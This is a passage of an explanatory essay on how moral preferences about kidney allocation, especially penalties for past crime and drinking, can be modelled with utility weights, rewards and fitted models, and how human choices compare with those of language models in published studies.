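The years gained are equal, as they are for a utilitarian, so the choice depends on the mismatches. The offender's ten years still count as good. Compared with the total of -14 if neither man got a kidney, saving the innocent patient adds 20 points and saving the offender adds 8. The offender therefore counts 0.4 times as much as an innocent person (8 ÷ 20).

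The result depends heavily on the figures. If the offender deserved only two years and each year of mismatch subtracted two points, giving him a kidney that nobody else could use would lower the total. His ten years would add 10 points, but his mismatch would grow from two years to eight and subtract another 12. A formula meant to settle who goes first would then score discarding the kidney above giving it to him. Most people who put offenders second probably don't want that, so researchers who fit such a formula should include cases where nobody else needs the organ.

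Other philosophers object to the theory itself. Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, argues that Feldman's version violates two crucial requirements but could be developed into a better theory. *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (2009) rejects the merit idea, the fit idea and a combination of the two. These objections are to a theory of what is good, so a formula can still describe how people choose even if it is a poor account of justice.

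### One innocent person against many culpable ones

If saving an innocent person counts as 1 and saving a culpable person counts as *w*, saving one innocent person beats saving two culpable people only when *w* is below 0.5. The weight of 0.4 meets this condition, since saving two culpable people then counts as 0.8, but saving three counts as 1.2 and would be preferred to saving the innocent person.

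Someone could instead hold that the innocent always come first, however many culpable people would die. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how philosophers recast such absolute rules in terms of value, for example by having each person assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But if innocent deaths had infinite disvalue, two would be no worse than one. James Dreier, whom Brown quotes, suggests a "lexically prior" weight, which works like alphabetical order. We would first compare how many innocent people each option saves, and consider the culpable only to break a tie.

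| Culpable people who could be saved instead of one innocent | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.1 | Innocent always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | save the innocent | save the innocent | save the innocent |
| 3 | save the culpable | save the innocent | save the innocent |
| 11 | save the culpable | save the culpable | save the innocent |

A utility function can represent even the rule that never flips, which favours saving one innocent person over any number of culpable people. One such function scores each rescue as the number of innocent people saved plus *m* ÷ (*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of culpable people saved. Two culpable people score 0.67 and a thousand score 0.999, so saving more of them is always better, but no number of them reaches the 1 point for saving one innocent person. Fixed weights per person cannot produce this pattern, so a model that adds them up would fail for people who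 hold the rule, even though those people do maximise a utility function.

*The Right, the Good and the Problem of Distinct Identities* argues that utilitarianism adjusted for justice gives justice this kind of absolute priority, and so becomes a non-consequentialist theory. This objection doesn't apply to the sum in the kidney example, because there three culpable people outweigh one innocent person.

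The boat experiments compared one innocent fisherman with two drunken motorboaters, which is too few to tell a weight of 0.4 from an absolute rule. Researchers would need to ask each participant about two, three, five, ten and perhaps a hundred culpable people, and examine individual answers as well as averages. If half the participants had a weight of 0.4 and half held the absolute rule, average support for the innocent person would drop at three culpable people and then level off, and no single weight would describe both groups. Someone who still favoured the innocent person over a hundred culpable people could hold the absolute rule or have a weight below 0.01.

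The questions should also include groups in which everyone is culpable. Someone who gives culpable lives no weight would also always save the innocent, but wouldn't care whether one culpable person or two survived. Participants preferred to save two people when everyone in the boats was drunk, so that view can't be typical.

Comparisons with two innocent people would test whether the penalty applies to each culpable person or once to the whole group. Against one innocent person, the preference flips at three culpable people whether each has a weight of 0.4 (3 × 0.4 = 1.2) or the group takes a single penalty of 1.2 (3 - 1.2 = 1.8). Against two innocent people, the single penalty makes the preference flip at four (4 - 1.2 = 2.8), while the 0.4 weight gives a tie at five and a flip at six.

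Uncertain rescues would provide another test. Suppose a lifeguard can either save one culpable person for certain or try to save one innocent person. If the culpable person's life has a weight of 0.4, the lifeguard should try for the innocent person when the chance of success is above 40%. Under a strict rule that the innocent come first, even a 1% chance would be enough. The formula *m* ÷ (*m* + 1) gives one culpable person 0.5 points, so a computer that maximised the expected score would try for the innocent person only if the chance were above 50%. A function can therefore match a rule when outcomes are certain but depart from it when they aren't, so designers need to ask people about risky choices as well.

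### Rewards and the past

AI systems that act over time often learn from rewards instead of comparisons. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns to make the total as high as possible. The reward usually depends on the action and on the present state, which is the system's description of how things are now. Researchers call the reward "Markov" if nothing earlier affects it.

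A past assault can still affect such a reward, but only if the present state includes a record of it, like the kidney model's entry for drinking before diagnosis.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture. In one example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but it can be any of the four. If the state records only the robot's position, no reward makes those four ways of behaving better than all the others.

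Fairness between patients can have the same structure. Suppose a hospital's managers would accept counting past drinking against both liver patients and heart patients, or against neither, but not against only one group. Patients of both kinds arrive whatever the hospital does. There are four rewards to set, for counting or ignoring past drinking in liver cases and in heart cases. The two consistent policies together use each reward once, and so do the two inconsistent policies. Both pairs therefore have the same total, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones.

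A record of how the hospital treats liver patients would solve the problem, because the reward could then favour treating heart patients the same way. Without the record, the system can learn to count drinking or to ignore it, but the reward can't express that either would be fine as long as the hospital is consistent.

Such cases turned up in nearly every setting that Abel and colleagues tested. They drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in tiny simulated environments, most with four states and three actions, and found some sets that no Markov reward could express. The more the acceptable behaviours differed from each other, the fewer sets a reward could express. They also give a method that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and reports when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a reward can express three broad classes of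 task.

Keeping full histories isn't practical either. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards based on them partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast. Recording only whether a patient drank heavily in each of the last 20 years already gives 2^20 possible histories, or more than a million. Designers therefore have to summarise, and a summary such as "heavy drinker" may omit the facts needed to tell whether a penalty was for blame or for risk.

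### The reason behind a learned weight

Suppose every heavy drinker in a set of training examples also has a high predicted risk of relapse, and nobody else does. A model could give each patient this penalty:

penalty = *a* × past heavy drinking + *b* × predicted heavy drinking

Each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The number *a* measures blame for the past and *b* measures concern about the future. If people's choices imply a total penalty of 3, any *a* and *b* that add up to 3 fit equally well. More examples of the same kind would measure the sum more precisely but wouldn't separate *a* from *b*.

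| | Blame only (*a* = 3, *b* = 0) | Forecast only (*a* = 0, *b* = 3) | Equal mixture (*a* = *b* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinker in the training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Former heavy drinker, ten years sober, with a prognosis equal to other patients' | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Never drank heavily, but likely to start | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The three versions give the same scores to every patient in their training data but different scores to a patient who has been sober for ten years. A simpler model with one "heavy drinker" box would also subtract 3 points from his score if someone ticked the box because of his past. This would happen even if everyone whose choices were used to train the model had been thinking only about relapse.

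Philosophers face a similar difficulty when two moral theories give the same verdicts. Portmore notes that one can "Kantianize" utilitarianism, by declaring that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure, as easily as one can consequentialize Kant. A theory recast this way agrees with the original about every possible case, so no choice could show which of the two a person holds. Blame and forecast agree only in the training examples, so researchers can separate them by adding patients for whom they differ.

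If people don't penalise the patient who has been sober for ten years, they may care only about relapse, or they may think he was once to blame but has earned forgiveness by staying sober. A patient who stopped drinking last month and has taken an imaginary drug that makes relapse impossible would help separate these explanations, provided people believed the drug worked, because his fault is recent but he can't relapse. If people penalise him but not the man who has been sober for ten years, forgiveness is the better explanation.

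Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers studying AI and moral judgement have mostly asked whether a system makes the same decisions as people, and have paid little attention to whether it reaches them in the same way. A transplant centre that follows the UK guidelines has to care about both, because the guidelines concern a patient's likely drinking after the operation. The centre would need to use *b* without *a*, and it can't separate the two using choices in which past drinking and predicted relapse always appear together.

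## Where fitted models and language models differ from people

To build a model that counts past conduct for the same reasons people do, designers need to know how people reach their decisions. Keswani and colleagues gathered direct evidence by interviewing 20 people, many of whom did not simply add up weighted features as a linear model does.

### Thresholds, dropped features and points

Participants used different kinds of thresholds. Three considered only whether a patient had any dependants, not how many. Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, because the researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live that long on average. Those who thought criminal history was relevant mainly had serious violent crimes in mind.

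Suppose Maria judges a patient more harshly for violent crimes but ignores all other crimes. A designer models her choices with a single feature, the number of crimes the patient has committed, and subtracts one point for each.

| Patient's record | Maria's penalty | Model's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| three thefts | 0 | 3 |
| one assault | 2 | 1 |
| no crimes | 0 | 0 |

Maria would choose the thief over the attacker, and the model would do the reverse. Changing the weight doesn't help. Any penalty per crime puts the thief last, and a weight of zero treats all three patients alike. A bonus per crime would put the thief above the attacker, but also the attacker above the patient with no record. The designer needs two features, one for violent crimes and one for the rest. Some surveys give only the number of "serious crimes" a patient has committed, so Maria would have to guess what the crimes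 were. A model trained on her answers might then penalise patients whose crimes she would have ignored.

Most participants also ignored how many hours a week a patient would be able to work after the transplant, and seven dismissed small differences in features they otherwise cared about. A linear model counts every difference in a feature it gives weight to, however small, so several differences that a participant would have dismissed can add up and outweigh the one crime he cared about.

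Some participants gave patients points for their favourable features. This method can give contradictory results if the patient who is better on a feature gets one point, however large the difference.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting | Violent crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Ed | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Fay | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Ed beats Dora by two points to one because he has waited longer and committed fewer crimes. Fay beats Ed on years gained and crimes, but Dora beats Fay on years gained and waiting time. The person choosing is following a simple rule without mistakes, yet no set of scores fits these choices, just as none fits the doctor's choices between Ann, Ben and Carl.

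Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six others said they were unsure of some of their judgements. People's accounts of their own reasoning can also be wrong. For example, someone who says he ignores working hours may still favour the patient who will work more.

### The same patients on ten occasions

People don't always make the same choice when they see the same two patients again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose between kidney patients in up to ten online sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and features rearranged. In the smaller of two studies, with 19 participants after exclusions, the descriptions gave the decades of life a patient would gain, the number of dependent children, drinking before diagnosis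 and the number of serious crimes. The larger study, with 52 participants, left out drinking and crime.

Two of the repeated pairs in the smaller study show that participants treated two serious crimes as a drawback that having a child could help to outweigh. In both pairs, one patient had committed two serious crimes and did not drink, while the other had no criminal record and had two drinks a day. Both patients would gain 20 years. When the patient without a record had two children and the offender had none, 8% of answers favoured the offender. When the offender had one child and the other patient had none, 59% did.

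When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, participants repeated their usual answer about 99% of the time. For the offender with one child, they did so 90% of the time. Someone who answered by coin toss in all ten sessions would do so about 62% of the time. Twelve of the 19 participants never changed their answer to this pair. In the larger study, participants went against their usual answer 12–14% of the time on contested pairs, and only five of the 52 were consistent on all six repeated pairs.

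Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and used the gap between the model's scores for two patients to measure how difficult the choice was for that person. In contested pairs, participants with a smaller gap tended to change their answers more often. In the larger study, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (11–14 seconds on average, compared with 9–10), so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes.

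Designers therefore have difficulty measuring the penalty for a crime. If 95% of people choose the patient with no record, we learn that there is a penalty but very little about its size. To estimate the size, researchers need pairs in which something else almost outweighs the crime, and people are least consistent on those pairs.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the smaller study, two models of the same person agreed on 81% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 75%. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. When the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, models trained on different sessions agreed only 88% of the time. The 81% agreement for real participants is seven percentage points lower, which suggests that how they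 decided also varied from day to day.

### Leaving the choice to a coin

A person who changes her answer may think either patient is an acceptable choice. If a survey doesn't offer a coin toss, she has to pick one, and may pick the other next time without having changed her mind.

Earlier work had mostly studied firm preferences, but *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) let participants flip a coin instead of choosing between two kidney patients, who were described by age, drinking and number of young dependants. The paper's models include two possible reasons for flipping the coin. The patients may be too similar, or the participant may think that both deserve the kidney or that neither does.

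These reasons lead to different behaviour. Suppose someone privately scores patients out of 10. If she flips a coin only when two scores are within one point of each other, she will choose between a 9 and a 7, and between a 3 and a 1. If she instead flips whenever both scores are above 5 or both are below it, she will flip for both of those pairs but choose between a 5.2 and a 4.9, where the first rule would have her flip. When both patients score low because of heavy drinking, the coin flip may express a judgement that neither deserves the kidney.

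### Nine language models choose a patient

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and will choose between two patients even if nobody has trained them on transplant decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices with those of nine such models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since superseded all nine, so the results may not hold for current ones.

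In 14 comparisons from McElfresh and colleagues, the models usually agreed with most people when patients differed in only one respect. They favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less reliable about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku generally preferred the patient with fewer.

The models differed more from people when one advantage had to be weighed against another. Dickerson and colleagues gave them the 28 comparisons from the eight-profile kidney survey, in which people on the whole ranked young heavy drinkers above old light drinkers in the same state of health. Five of the nine models reversed that order. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash decided first by drinking habits, whatever the patients' age or health, while both DeepSeek models always decided first by age. People were more flexible and sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had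 a history of cancer.

Some of these priorities depended on how the researchers ran the test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they had access to their earlier questions and answers, but age ahead of drinking when they did not. The Norwegian doctors' answers also seemed to depend on what they had just read.

Another result probably reflects an error in the experiment. One pair of patients differed by one drink a day. At the standard randomness setting, five models always chose the lighter drinker, but at a lower and a higher setting they always chose the heavier one. The same five models also reversed their choice on a pair that differed by one dependant. The reversals are so uniform that the patients seem to have been swapped in some runs, so this is weak evidence that the models would ever favour heavier drinking.

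### Crime in contested cases

Dickerson and colleagues also used Boerstler and colleagues' repeated pairs and asked each model about every pair 30 times. The models closely matched people in the clear cases, where more than 90% of people typically agreed. In contested cases, most models often chose the patient whom only a minority of people had chosen.

In many models, differences between patients in children or drinking did not outweigh serious crimes, even where people were willing to make that trade-off. A model that never allows this trade-off gives a clean record the kind of absolute priority that some philosophers give to innocence.

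But the models may have given too little weight to children rather than too much to crime. Several also differed from people on dependants in cases that didn't involve crime. In the pair where 59% of answers favoured the offender, he was also the patient with a child, so a model that ignored children would have less reason to choose him. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart with a pair of childless patients, one who has committed two serious crimes and one who drinks.

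The models' choices, like people's, don't show whether the penalty for past misconduct reflects a judgement about what the patient deserves or a prediction of future danger. The models may also just be reproducing a pattern in their training text.

### How much the answers vary

Models gave much more uniform answers than groups of people. In the 14 comparisons, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. Each model answered the full set 60 times, and the share of its answers that went against its own most common choice ranged from 0.2% to 6.2% across models. Llama 3.3 had the lowest share, with two such answers out of 840.

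The human figure measures disagreement between people, while each model's figure measures how often that model changes its answer. A closer comparison is with individuals in Boerstler and colleagues' studies, who went against their own usual choices 4–7% of the time across all the repeated pairs. The pairs were different, but by this standard some of the models were only a little more consistent than an ordinary person.

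Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing a model with a group because a hospital might use a single model for thousands of patients. If the model always followed the majority, a drinker whom 60% of the public would pass over would never get the kidney, much as heavy drinkers always lost ties to otherwise identical light drinkers in the adapted kidney exchange. A hospital could avoid this without using a less consistent model by having the model estimate how opinion is split, then deciding openly how to use that estimate.

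The models also rarely flipped a coin when given the option. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less often than people. The researchers replaced the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely chose these options. A doctor reading a model's recommendation might therefore not realise that many people would have considered the patients equal.

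### Training language models on people's choices

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four models that their developers let others modify. The examples came from 132 people who had each judged 40 random pairs of patients, described by age, drinking and dependants. The researchers trained the models on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the other ten.

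The table shows how often each model predicted the person's decision. The last two rows show much simpler models that the researchers trained only on these data. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort patients.

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin toss, before | With a coin toss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
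| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the models were only slightly better than guessing when there were two options. Fine-tuning improved Qwen 3 14B the most, by almost 19 points, but a decision tree did just as well. A hospital that only needed to predict these choices would have little reason to use a language model. The test decisions came from the same 132 people as the training examples, so we don't know how well the models would predict anyone else.

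Before fine-tuning, the models chose the lighter drinker significantly less often than people did, but afterwards their rate was close to the human one.

Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but often for the wrong pairs. The person had made a firm choice in more than 60% of the cases where the models flipped a coin, and the models did not flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A model can therefore express uncertainty about as often as people do, but about different decisions.

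Language models predicted a person's decisions poorly when they were shown that person's past decisions without any further training. The researchers gave eight models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. The models were right 51–64% of the time. A decision tree trained on the same 20 decisions was right 77% of the time, and a small neural network 82%, so the examples contained enough information for much better predictions.

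### Whether a model should smooth out the differences

A designer could reply that a model shouldn't copy everything people do, because people get tired, misread questions and use shortcuts when there is too much to think about. If someone usually chooses the patient without a criminal record and occasionally chooses the other by mistake, a model that always chooses the first may represent her values better than her own answers do. After their interviews, Keswani and colleagues partly agree, and think a model should ignore errors that people make in applying their own well-considered rules.

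The reply is convincing for random slips. Suppose that 85% of the time a person gives the answer she would stand by, and that her slips are independent. If researchers ask her once, they get the wrong answer 15% of the time. If they ask three times and take the majority answer, they get the wrong one only about 6% of the time (3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061).

Averaging can't correct a model that gets someone's rule wrong. Maria always chooses the thief over the attacker, and a model that counts crimes mispredicts her choice every time. Errors that keep going in the same direction for the same kind of patient aren't random noise, and designers can test for them.

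It is harder to say what to do when people change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants judged pairs of kidney patients described by eight features, including past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. When a pair was repeated, they changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

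The researchers argue that these changes aren't just random noise because people changed their answers more often when a choice was difficult for them, but random noise would produce the same pattern. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone whose values never change will choose a patient 95% of the time if his score is 19 times the other patient's, and 50% of the time if their scores are equal, so she will change her answer most often when the scores are closest.

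Changes over time are better evidence against pure noise. Models fitted to two of a person's sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (-0.12). In three of the four tests, the 153 participants with the least stable answers and models also became harder to predict as they answered more questions after the training session. Random slips at a constant rate wouldn't make people harder to predict over time, but growing boredom might, by making their later answers more careless.

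Other participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. A man might count both crime and drinking in his first session, but only crime in his fifth. He may have thought it over and decided that drinking shouldn't matter, or he may have stopped reading the line about drinking. A designer should use his later answers in the first case and his earlier ones in the second, but can't tell from his choices alone which case applies.

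It would also be a mistake to average out disagreement between people. If some people penalise a violent crime heavily and others ignore it, a moderate penalty may match nobody's view. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which used choices collected over two weeks, models fitted to individuals predicted better than models fitted to a group. Keswani and colleagues also found that individual models predicted better than a language model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers, though these were different kinds of model.

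Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out the inconsistency to people who keep changing their answers, and asking for reasons as well as choices. If a participant passes over a violent offender on Monday but chooses him on Thursday, researchers could show her both answers and ask which she stands by, or whether she would rather decide by coin toss.
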